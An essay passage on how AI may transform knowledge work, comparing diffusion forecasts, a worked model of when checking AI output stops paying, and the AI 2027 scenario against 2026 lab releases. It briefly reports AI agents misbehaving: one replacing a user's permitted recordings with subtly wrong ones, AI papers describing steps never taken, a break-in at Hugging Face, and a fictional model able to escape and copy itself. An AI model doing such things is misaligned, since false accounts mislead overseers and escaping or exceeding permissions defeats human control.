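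Legal bills might not fall. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that because lawyers compete so hard, AI can start an arms race in which each side produces more documents and the other side needs AI to read them.

### What the authors said in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) applied their view to programmers in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published that June. Programmers do the work AI is best at, and they had adopted it exceptionally fast. Narayanan and Kapoor compare much office work to a sandwich with three layers, in which people decide what to do, do it, and then deliver the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't remove the other two. They think the evidence is already enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold. They expect most other professions to be even safer, because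 regulation protects them more.

The sandwich explains well why a job can survive the loss of its main task, but it is less reassuring about how many people will have that job. If carrying out the work used to take most of a team's time, a firm might keep every layer of the sandwich and need only half the team, as the paralegal's firm found when it didn't replace her colleagues.

Narayanan also seems to have become more open to large changes. The abstract of his May talk, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), begins by describing the possibility of AI automating most cognitive labour as "worth taking seriously". In a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement,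 in which AI keeps improving AI.

This condition matters because in their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI improved itself, since a better design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. They admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In the keynote, the condition became part of the main claim, although Narayanan also explained why self-improvement did not worry him much. In August, *At a glance* listed two case studies in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. A view that depends on such findings is less secure than one that depends on how long people take to reorganise an office.

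### AI that helps with its own adoption

A capable enough AI could do much of the work of fitting itself into an office, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. At an insurer, it could read the manuals, rewrite the forms, test itself on last year's claims and train the staff. Patel made a similar argument to Karpathy, saying that when an experienced and clever immigrant arrives in a country, nobody has to work out how to integrate her into the economy, because she gets a job or starts a company herself. With billions of such workers, growth might resemble that of Hong Kong or Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10 per cent a year for decades.

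Karpathy was willing to be persuaded, but he thought Patel was imagining a complete human in a box, whereas real systems would do some tasks and fail at others. Their disagreement is therefore about reliability. An office would have to manage an agent that succeeds at 12 per cent of long tasks, but could hand over much of the managing to one that succeeds at 98 per cent.

Cotra describes a world in which companies that don't let AI make their main decisions can't compete with those that do, so human chief executives are in charge only "on paper". Narayanan agrees that companies are heading this way, though he expects the change to take decades. He compares it to the internet, without which hardly any company could compete today. But the internet took perhaps fifteen years to go from a curiosity to a necessity, and AI might spread faster because, unlike the internet, it could help companies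 adopt it.

Cotra also thinks she and Narayanan are asking different questions. His estimate of decades is for AI to reach even the most cautious hospital or law firm. She is more worried about the first place where AI has very large effects, which could come much sooner, especially if the use is harmful, since criminals don't wait for regulators or insurers. Narayanan named some things that would change his mind. For example, he told her it would be "a big shift" if, in 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it.

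Mowshowitz criticises Karpathy more strongly. He doesn't see how AI that can do any digital job could leave growth at 2 per cent. Karpathy guesses that knowledge work makes up 10 to 20 per cent of economic value, while Mowshowitz puts it at about 75 per cent. Mowshowitz's figure is very rough, because he got the starting numbers from a chatbot, counted mixed jobs as half knowledge work and assumed that knowledge work is worth twice as much as other work. But the true share could be far lower and 2 per cent growth would still be hard to believe.

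He also points out that Karpathy says growth will become "extremely vertical" and the world "very foreign". The first claim is mathematically consistent with steady 2 per cent growth, which does look vertical on a long enough chart. But people already live in an economy that grows at about that rate, and most of them don't find it foreign.

Diffusion can also be faster than it looks while the numbers are small. Mowshowitz compares self-driving cars to Covid-19 in January 2020, when cases were few but growing quickly. Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. He cited a forecast of 500,000 by the end of that year, which would still be only 0.5 per cent of American taxi and ride-hailing trips. If the number then kept doubling every eight months, it would reach half of all those trips in under four and a half years. That probably won't happen, because companies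 have to build the cars and cities have to allow them, but software has fewer such limits.

Even Karpathy puts AGI only about a decade away, which Mowshowitz says is "still not that much time". Estimates of the later stages are not very stable either. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier from one survey to the next.

Competition can also bypass the slowest of the four stages, reorganisation. An old company takes years to reorganise because its staff, contracts and software all fit the old way of working. A new company can design itself around AI from the start, though it would still need a licence and capital. If an established insurer took fifteen years to rebuild its claims department, it might lose its customers within five to a new insurer that used AI to handle claims.

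## The view that it arrives suddenly as a remote colleague

An established firm would have far less to reorganise if an AI could fit into its existing office. The AI would get a login, read the files, ask about anything unclear and hand in finished work, much like someone who has just started a job from home. Such a system is usually called a "drop-in remote worker", a term from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thought that by 2027 AI was on course to do almost every job that people can do remotely. Altman's "virtual co-worker" is a more junior version.

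Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that the economic effect will come in a jump, even if the models improve steadily. To get much out of a weaker model, firms have to go through the kind of slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and a better model may come out before they finish. A drop-in worker would need hardly any such reorganisation. If it appeared while firms were still fitting in the weaker models, they would go from using little of what AI can do to using most of it. Aschenbrenner calls this a "sonic boom" effect and says the jump could be "somewhat discontinuous".

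*We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be*, an earlier essay from Am I Stronger Yet, compares the threshold to the speed a rocket needs to reach orbit. A rocket that reaches 99 per cent of that speed falls back to Earth, but a slightly more powerful one can go on to explore the solar system.

### From chatbot to colleague

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 was already smart enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but he compared it to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago. She isn't much use yet because she hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team, though she will be in a month. He thought a model that could take in enough text at once might become useful in the same way, by reading the company's files and old messages.

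GPT-4 also couldn't work on anything for long. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, which at that rate equals a few minutes' thought. A few hundred thousand would equal a working week, and several million would equal months. Finally, GPT-4 could not use a computer as people do to join video calls, send emails and open whatever program the job requires.

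By late 2026, AI companies had made much progress on the last two problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To test a long project, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 other agents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

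This is much faster progress than some well-informed people expected. In a podcast with Barnett, when both were researchers at the institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil guessed that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away. He thought models were improving quickly at mathematics but slowly at carrying out plans and at common sense. One of his examples was Claude playing a Pokémon game. Its training data included countless guides to the game, but it still needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 the best models were winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic level of Slay the Spire, a strategy game they had struggled with six months earlier. Playing a video game is very different from working in an accounts office, but the progress Erdil considered slow has sped up.

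### How much time a person saves

A simple calculation shows how steady improvement could bring a sudden change. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. If an AI does it instead, she needs 20 minutes to check the result, and if the AI has failed, she does the whole task herself. If p is the failure rate, the time she can expect to spend, in minutes, is

T = 20 + 60p

She spends 20 minutes checking the AI's work on each task, and when it has failed, she does the 60-minute task herself. If the AI fails half the time, she spends an average of 50 minutes per task. If it fails more than two times in three, she would be faster without it. When failures fall to one in ten, her average drops to 26 minutes. But however good the AI gets, she can never do more than three times as many tasks as before, because she still has to check each one.

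She can get past this limit only if she stops checking. Suppose a failure she doesn't catch takes ten hours to fix later. Without checking, she can expect to spend 600p minutes per task.

| Failure rate | She checks every task | She checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 300 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 1% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.1% | 20 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

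It makes sense to stop checking once failures are rarer than one in 27. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, she can get through a hundred times as many tasks as she did by hand.

Both methods take her about 22 minutes on average at one in 27, so her average time bends sharply there instead of jumping, but she would still experience a jump. One week she spends at least 20 minutes on every task, and the next she spends no time on nearly all of them and ten hours on the occasional one that goes badly wrong.

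The threshold also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If an uncaught failure took 100 hours to fix, she should keep checking until failures fell to about one in 300. A firm might therefore stop checking its meeting minutes years before it stopped checking its tax returns.

### The first weeks

One Monday, an AI called Robin joins the company chat at a furniture wholesaler and asks where to find the supplier contracts. By Tuesday it has read six years of invoices and is asking about a discount that nobody remembers agreeing to. On Thursday the accounts manager notices that the backlog is gone. Starting another copy of Robin is much easier than recruiting a bookkeeper, so there are five Robins by the second week and twenty by the fourth. The manager still runs her team of six people, but she now spends most of her day reading the Robins' summaries and deciding which late-paying customers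 to treat gently.

At first the firm cuts jobs without dismissing anyone. It withdraws an advertisement for a junior bookkeeper, and when one of the six leaves in the spring, it doesn't replace him. Firms find it much easier to stop hiring than to dismiss staff, since they owe nothing to people they never took on. The first person to lose out may therefore be a school leaver who never learns that the job existed.

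Clients can drop freelancers even more easily, by not posting a project. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on the freelance platform Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. However, research described in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* also found larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

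In this story, the staff meet an AI that can already do nearly all of a bookkeeper's work, whereas with Karpathy's autonomy slider they would have watched it take over the job part by part.

### Shumer's comparison with Covid

Millions of people came across this view in February 2026 through an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant. Business AI's *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reports that it had 65 million views within two days. In the shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer asks readers to remember February 2020, about three weeks before everything changed, when people who stockpiled toilet paper seemed eccentric. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than the pandemic. Ezra Klein had already made the comparison in the *New York Times*,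 also mentioning toilet paper, in a passage that Am I Stronger Yet quotes.

Shumer draws on his own work. He describes an app to an AI in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to find the app finished. The AI has also opened it, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the AI and correcting its work. He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years. He says the change was less like a light switch than like noticing that rising water has reached your chest. His description is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of steady improvement with a sudden effect.

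Programmers may have felt this first partly because much of their work is quick to check. Shumer still tests every app himself, but he can test one in an hour that would have taken him weeks to build. A lawyer may need nearly as long to check a long contract from an AI as to write it herself, so she would gain much less from an AI that failed equally often.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objects that Shumer gives no data on reliability. Shumer cites a well-known benchmark from the research organisation METR that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. He doesn't mention that the benchmark counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, or that the tasks are all coding. This is a serious omission, because in the example above, an AI that succeeds half the time saves a person only ten minutes in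 the hour.

Marcus also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was building an app with recordings of English sounds. Her AI deleted the recordings, which she had permission to use, and replaced them with its own, which were all subtly wrong. Someone clicking through the app might never have noticed. A programmer whom Marcus knows agrees with Shumer that AI can now sometimes finish a job from a description alone, but thinks this makes it more dangerous, because people trust work that looks right. In terms of the table, people may stop checking while the AI still fails one time in ten, and so save no time.

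Pedro Pavón disputes the comparison in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, arguing that a virus spreads whether or not institutions are ready, but AI has to get through procurement, regulation and liability rules. Shumer partly agrees, saying that jobs in which someone has to sign off and take legal responsibility "buy time". Pavón is probably right about the timing, but the comparison is better than he allows, because institutions made many of the sudden changes in 2020. Employers and governments that normally take months to decide closed offices and schools within days. A firm could decide just as quickly to stop checking an AI's work, although no emergency forces every firm to do so in the same week.

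Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), in a reply also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI can do complex work at record speed but object to the fear. They argue that opening the original piece with a disease that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that it hides the fact that anyone with a smartphone can now build things that once took a team. They have a point about the opportunity, but that opportunity does little for a bookkeeper whose employer has the same AI.

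### What still separates an agent from an employee

Much of what makes an employee useful is knowledge that nobody writes down. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test from Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, gives an example. Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks an AI agent whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly tells her that she would meet the residence rule for a large tax break on either date. It doesn't mention that she will stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which a good accountant would tell her without being asked.

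Agents have improved here, but from a low base. The Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, measures how often an AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best score rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in under eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes any that involve dealing directly with the client, where much of the tacit knowledge is needed.

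Epoch AI tested the models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch used only 11 tasks, but its test comes closer to Aschenbrenner's idea than most because the models had to find the background information themselves.

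AI models do much worse when they have to find a lot of information. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a test made up of 206 long professional tasks. In one, the AI has to find the facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12 per cent of the work when the test came out in November 2026, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

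Agents also misjudge what people want. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, but he describes a similar problem in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked it to turn a famously hard literature course into something fun. Its first version was accurate and joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but never noticed one by itself.

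Better agents have done little to weaken the objection about liability. If a Robin pays the wrong supplier, the wholesaler can't sue it, and the manager has to answer for the mistake, so she would want a truthful account of what it did. In a Carnegie Mellon test covered by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems wrote 135 papers on open scientific problems, and about 114 failed checks for research integrity, most often because the AI described steps it had never taken. The firm can't yet leave the checking to another AI. When the Remote Labor Index tried AI judges, they gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high.

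Giving an agent access to a firm's systems now depends more on trust than on technology. An agent that can use ordinary programs doesn't need the IT department to build special connections. But to do a bookkeeper's work it would need to see bank details and confidential emails, and a firm would be rash to give most agents that access. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes a test with realistic inboxes, calendars and phishing emails. The agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7 per cent of attempts. In a task about handing over a laptop, they failed to hide a confidential code for uploads to a bank 18.6 per cent of the time. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 per cent of cases.

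The last objection is that employees learn on the job. Agents can now read the files, which is the first part of this learning, much better than GPT-4 could. But a new bookkeeper who is corrected by her manager in March will probably not make the same mistake in June. An agent can keep notes, which work well for facts, such as which supplier invoices in euros, but it is harder to write a note that teaches judgement.

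Agents are also inconsistent. In the test with the inboxes, the researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A manager can't safely stop checking such a colleague's work, even on a task it has done correctly before.

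Aschenbrenner allowed for some of this, warning that progress might stall at "expert chatbots" and that regulation could slow AI's spread in medicine and law. His date is still a year away, but Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had predicted. At that success rate, the woman in the example would still spend 32 minutes of every 60 on the task.

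The jump may also happen one task at a time. AI's abilities are uneven, so a firm would probably stop checking its work on invoices first, then on routine letters, and much later on contracts. A bookkeeper who processes invoices all day would lose most of her work at once, while a manager who does forty different things in a week might lose them one by one over several years.

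## The view that laboratories have it first and the public meets it late

The laboratory that builds the first really good AI worker may prefer to keep it rather than sell it to other firms. AI research is done at a computer, so a few thousand copies could work on designing the next model. General AI could then exist for months before most people could try it, and they would get several steps of progress in a single release.

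The best-known account of how this might happen is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story that follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month as its models take over its research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his co-authors drew on industry trends and about 25 tabletop exercises. When they published the story in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

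### What the public sees in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 uses a multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research on algorithms. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much of this progress in one month as it would in three months without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to growing computing power, which AI help does not speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

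| Month | Inside OpenBrain | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1 roughly doubles the pace of work on algorithms | Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples it | Nothing new |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person, and the multiplier reaches 4 | Nothing new |
| June 2027 | The multiplier reaches 10, and most of the human staff have nothing useful left to add | Nothing new |
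| July 2027 | Agent-3 goes on improving | Agent-3-mini, with an announcement that OpenBrain has achieved AGI |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research, and the multiplier is about 50 | Nothing newer than Agent-3-mini |

For the first half of 2027, a bookkeeper in this story would notice little. She has Agent-1-mini, a cheap version of a model that works like a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. She may have read about a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, or have a nephew who can't find his first programming job. Only the team that built Agent-2, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before OpenBrain deploys them, but OpenBrain counts only outside release as deployment, so it doesn't tell the institute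 about Agent-2. Academics, politicians and journalists mostly underestimate the pace of progress, partly because they can't use the new models and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction.

In July, after other American companies release models nearly as good as the ones OpenBrain had in January, OpenBrain changes course and releases Agent-3-mini. This model is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and still better than OpenBrain's typical employee. Firms almost stop hiring programmers, while consultants who can fit AI into a business have more work than ever. Studios make polished video games in a month. One American in ten, most of them young, considers an AI a close friend. Sixty per cent of the public disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 per cent approve.

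AI 2027 describes the public mood: "Everyone knows something big is happening but no one agrees on what it is." In the scenario, sceptics point out what Agent-3-mini still can't do. They may well be right about that model, but OpenBrain already has a better one, so the public is arguing about whether AGI has arrived on the basis of an outdated product.

### Late 2026 in the story and in fact

*AI 2027* came closest to the truth about what would happen inside the laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, concluded that models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to build them. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should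 they be?* (2026). In *AI 2027*, doubled work on algorithms makes overall progress about one and a half times faster by the end of 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have been ahead of the story, which Gary Marcus had dismissed as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

The secrecy may also have started earlier than in the story, where OpenBrain first withholds a model in January 2027. By November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Some of that delay is ordinary preparation. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, so a model that is finished in October and still unreleased in early November is not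 suspicious. A model that staff have been using since July, while customers use an older one, is closer to the story.

The announcement of AGI also came early, in a way. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that the "AGI era" had begun, ten months before OpenBrain announces AGI.

The companies behaved much less like those in the story. In the story, OpenBrain races ahead while its weaker rivals ask for regulation to slow it down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading laboratories to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Anthropic also let outsiders in to measure its progress, which OpenBrain never does. The public also learned about some dangers by accident, as when OpenAI had to disclose its models' break-in at Hugging Face. In the story, only insiders know that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself.

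This evidence supports the first part of the story moderately well and the rest less well. The authors say their forecast is much better grounded through the end of 2026 than after it, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends. From 2027, the forecast depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. They think the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

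### How Kokotajlo's earlier story turned out

Kokotajlo had already used this method in *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023, and continued in this way to 2026. In 2026 he went through the results with an editor in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

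He had been right about a surprising amount. He predicted intense excitement about chatbots in 2023, with training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. For 2025, he wrote that it would be fashionable to let models work longer before they answered, which describes the "thinking" models well. He also expected researchers to set up situations in which AI behaved treacherously, and everyone else to argue about what the results meant. For 2026, he wrote that the age of the AI assistant had finally dawned, but that AI had still not sped up world economic growth.

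Some of Kokotajlo's other predictions came true earlier than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, notes that America restricted chip exports to China in 2022, which Kokotajlo had predicted for 2024, and that AI learned to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, which he had predicted for 2025.

His largest mistakes were about society. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet by 2026 into territories ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. In one example, American Mormons build their own email service, social network and payment system. Nothing like this happened, although Kokotajlo told Collier that the effect of AI propaganda is hard to measure and might be larger than people realise. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage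 got worse. He imagined assistants that would play video games with their users, but didn't work out that this would cost a lot and earn little.

Collier suggested that people with bold forecasts about AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth and said that, if anything, he had underestimated how far AI would spread, since he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and there were already billions. He has a point about the number of users, but he was much better at predicting what laboratories would build than what companies would find worth selling or what people would do with it. The parts of *AI 2027* about the public are mostly predictions about products and how people use them, so it would be a mistake to rely on details such as the approval ratings and the AI friends.

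The essay's success is also somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember the scenarios that came true. Kokotajlo himself thinks his record should count for something but not too much. *AI 2027* looked fewer years ahead, but he says it has to get more technological changes right, including new kinds of model and the intelligence explosion, and each added prediction lowers the chance that the whole scenario is right.

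### Why a laboratory might keep its best model

The strongest motive for keeping a model private is the research advantage, which could make a good enough model worth more kept secret than sold. Suppose two laboratories are level, and one builds a model that doubles the speed of research. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it makes twelve months' progress while its rival makes six, and ends up six months ahead. If it sells the model at once, its rival can use it too, and the two stay roughly level.

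Computing power is also scarce, and chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. Large models are expensive to run, so a company may wait until it has made a cheaper version, as OpenBrain does. Rivals can also partly copy a released model by training their own on its answers, a method known as distillation.

A laboratory may also hold a model back because it is dangerous. In *AI 2027*, outside testers give Agent-3-mini extra training on published biological data, and it then produces alarmingly good instructions for making a weapon. OpenBrain can sell the model only because it runs on the company's own computers, where users can't retrain it, and because users struggle to get it to break its rules. Another danger is that a model may not reliably follow instructions. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, OpenAI withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for this reason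 and released a cheaper one, Sol, instead. Most customers would have noticed only a new model at a lower price.

A user can't easily tell whether a company is holding back its newest model to protect the public, save money or get ahead of its rivals, because in each case she has an older one.

### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers what they thought laboratories would do. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

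The study gives two figures for how many expected secrecy. In its summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The more detailed results cover only the 20 people who gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The study doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is probably safer, because it leaves out unclear answers.

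The researchers' reasons are more useful than the totals.

| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Releasing them would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is limited and worth more in research | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse them | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Governments would step in | 7 |
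| Some companies' culture or business model favours openness | 6 |
| Outside customers know of valuable uses that laboratories don't | 4 |
| Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a laboratory would be worse off renting the same computing to a customer for $200,000. But it needs cash to pay for the chips. A startup founder in the study thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a leading company added that laboratories know far less about every other field than about AI, so they have a lot to gain from trading with the rest of the world.

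Several interviewees described a compromise in which a company keeps its full model to itself and sells weaker versions. I think this is the most likely outcome, since it brings in money without giving away the research advantage. It is also hard for customers to detect, because an accountant with a good new model can't tell whether the laboratory has a better one.

The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through recommendations and contacts, some from an AI safety training programme. That probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously. Only one author worked out the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers,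 who see more of the technology but also have more reason to believe in it.

### How sudden the releases of 2026 were

Claude Mythos Preview is the nearest real counterpart to Agent-2. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at hacking and those organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In June the company gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public waited about two months for a comparable model, but anyone who followed the news in April knew that Mythos existed. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself for at least six months and doesn't tell the public what it has.

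The size of the jump depended on the work people did. Epoch AI judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but said its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A bank's security team had good reason to feel that these capabilities had arrived early, while a bookkeeper at the same bank might have noticed only repeated prompts to restart her computer for updates.

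General ability rose more smoothly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single scale, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched some two months earlier. At the old rate, five points would have taken

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

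So the record rose about twice as fast as usual, but by an amount people had seen many times before. Epoch reported eight days after Fable 5.2 came out that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

The release in *AI 2027* would be a much larger jump. With the scenario's multipliers, and algorithms accounting for half of progress, OpenBrain makes about 17 months of ordinary progress between January and June 2027. At 14 points a year, that is about 20 points on Epoch's index. Agent-3-mini is weaker than OpenBrain's best model, so its users would not get the whole gain at once, but they could easily get two or three times the jump of November 2026. No release in 2026 shows how people would react to a jump of that size.

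### The forecast of November 2026

METR's report had its greatest effect on people who already expected rapid change. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new AI Futures Project forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds that it would happen before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

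METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4 per cent.

They then project the trend forward in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI increases their output gives mid-2028. A third method keeps only the simulated futures from the group's existing model that match the 1.7 figure, and half of those reach the milestone by February 2027. That date moves later if the simulated futures must also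 show a small effect in May 2026, as seems to have been the case.

These methods are less independent than they look, because much of the evidence comes from one company over a short period. METR says it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and a forecast built on 1.3 would be far less dramatic. Some of the data are also weak. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company was progressing only about twice as fast. The staff probably exaggerated and were also held up by experiments that still took just as long to run.

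Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but it also shows how little the public can come to know even when a laboratory is trying to be fairly open. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. If so, the public learned of it almost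 four months later.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027* and moved his prediction to around 2030. By spring he had moved his even-odds date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and a little more confidence in them. Three months later Lifland moved his own date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but dates that can move by three years in a few months are a poor basis for planning a career.

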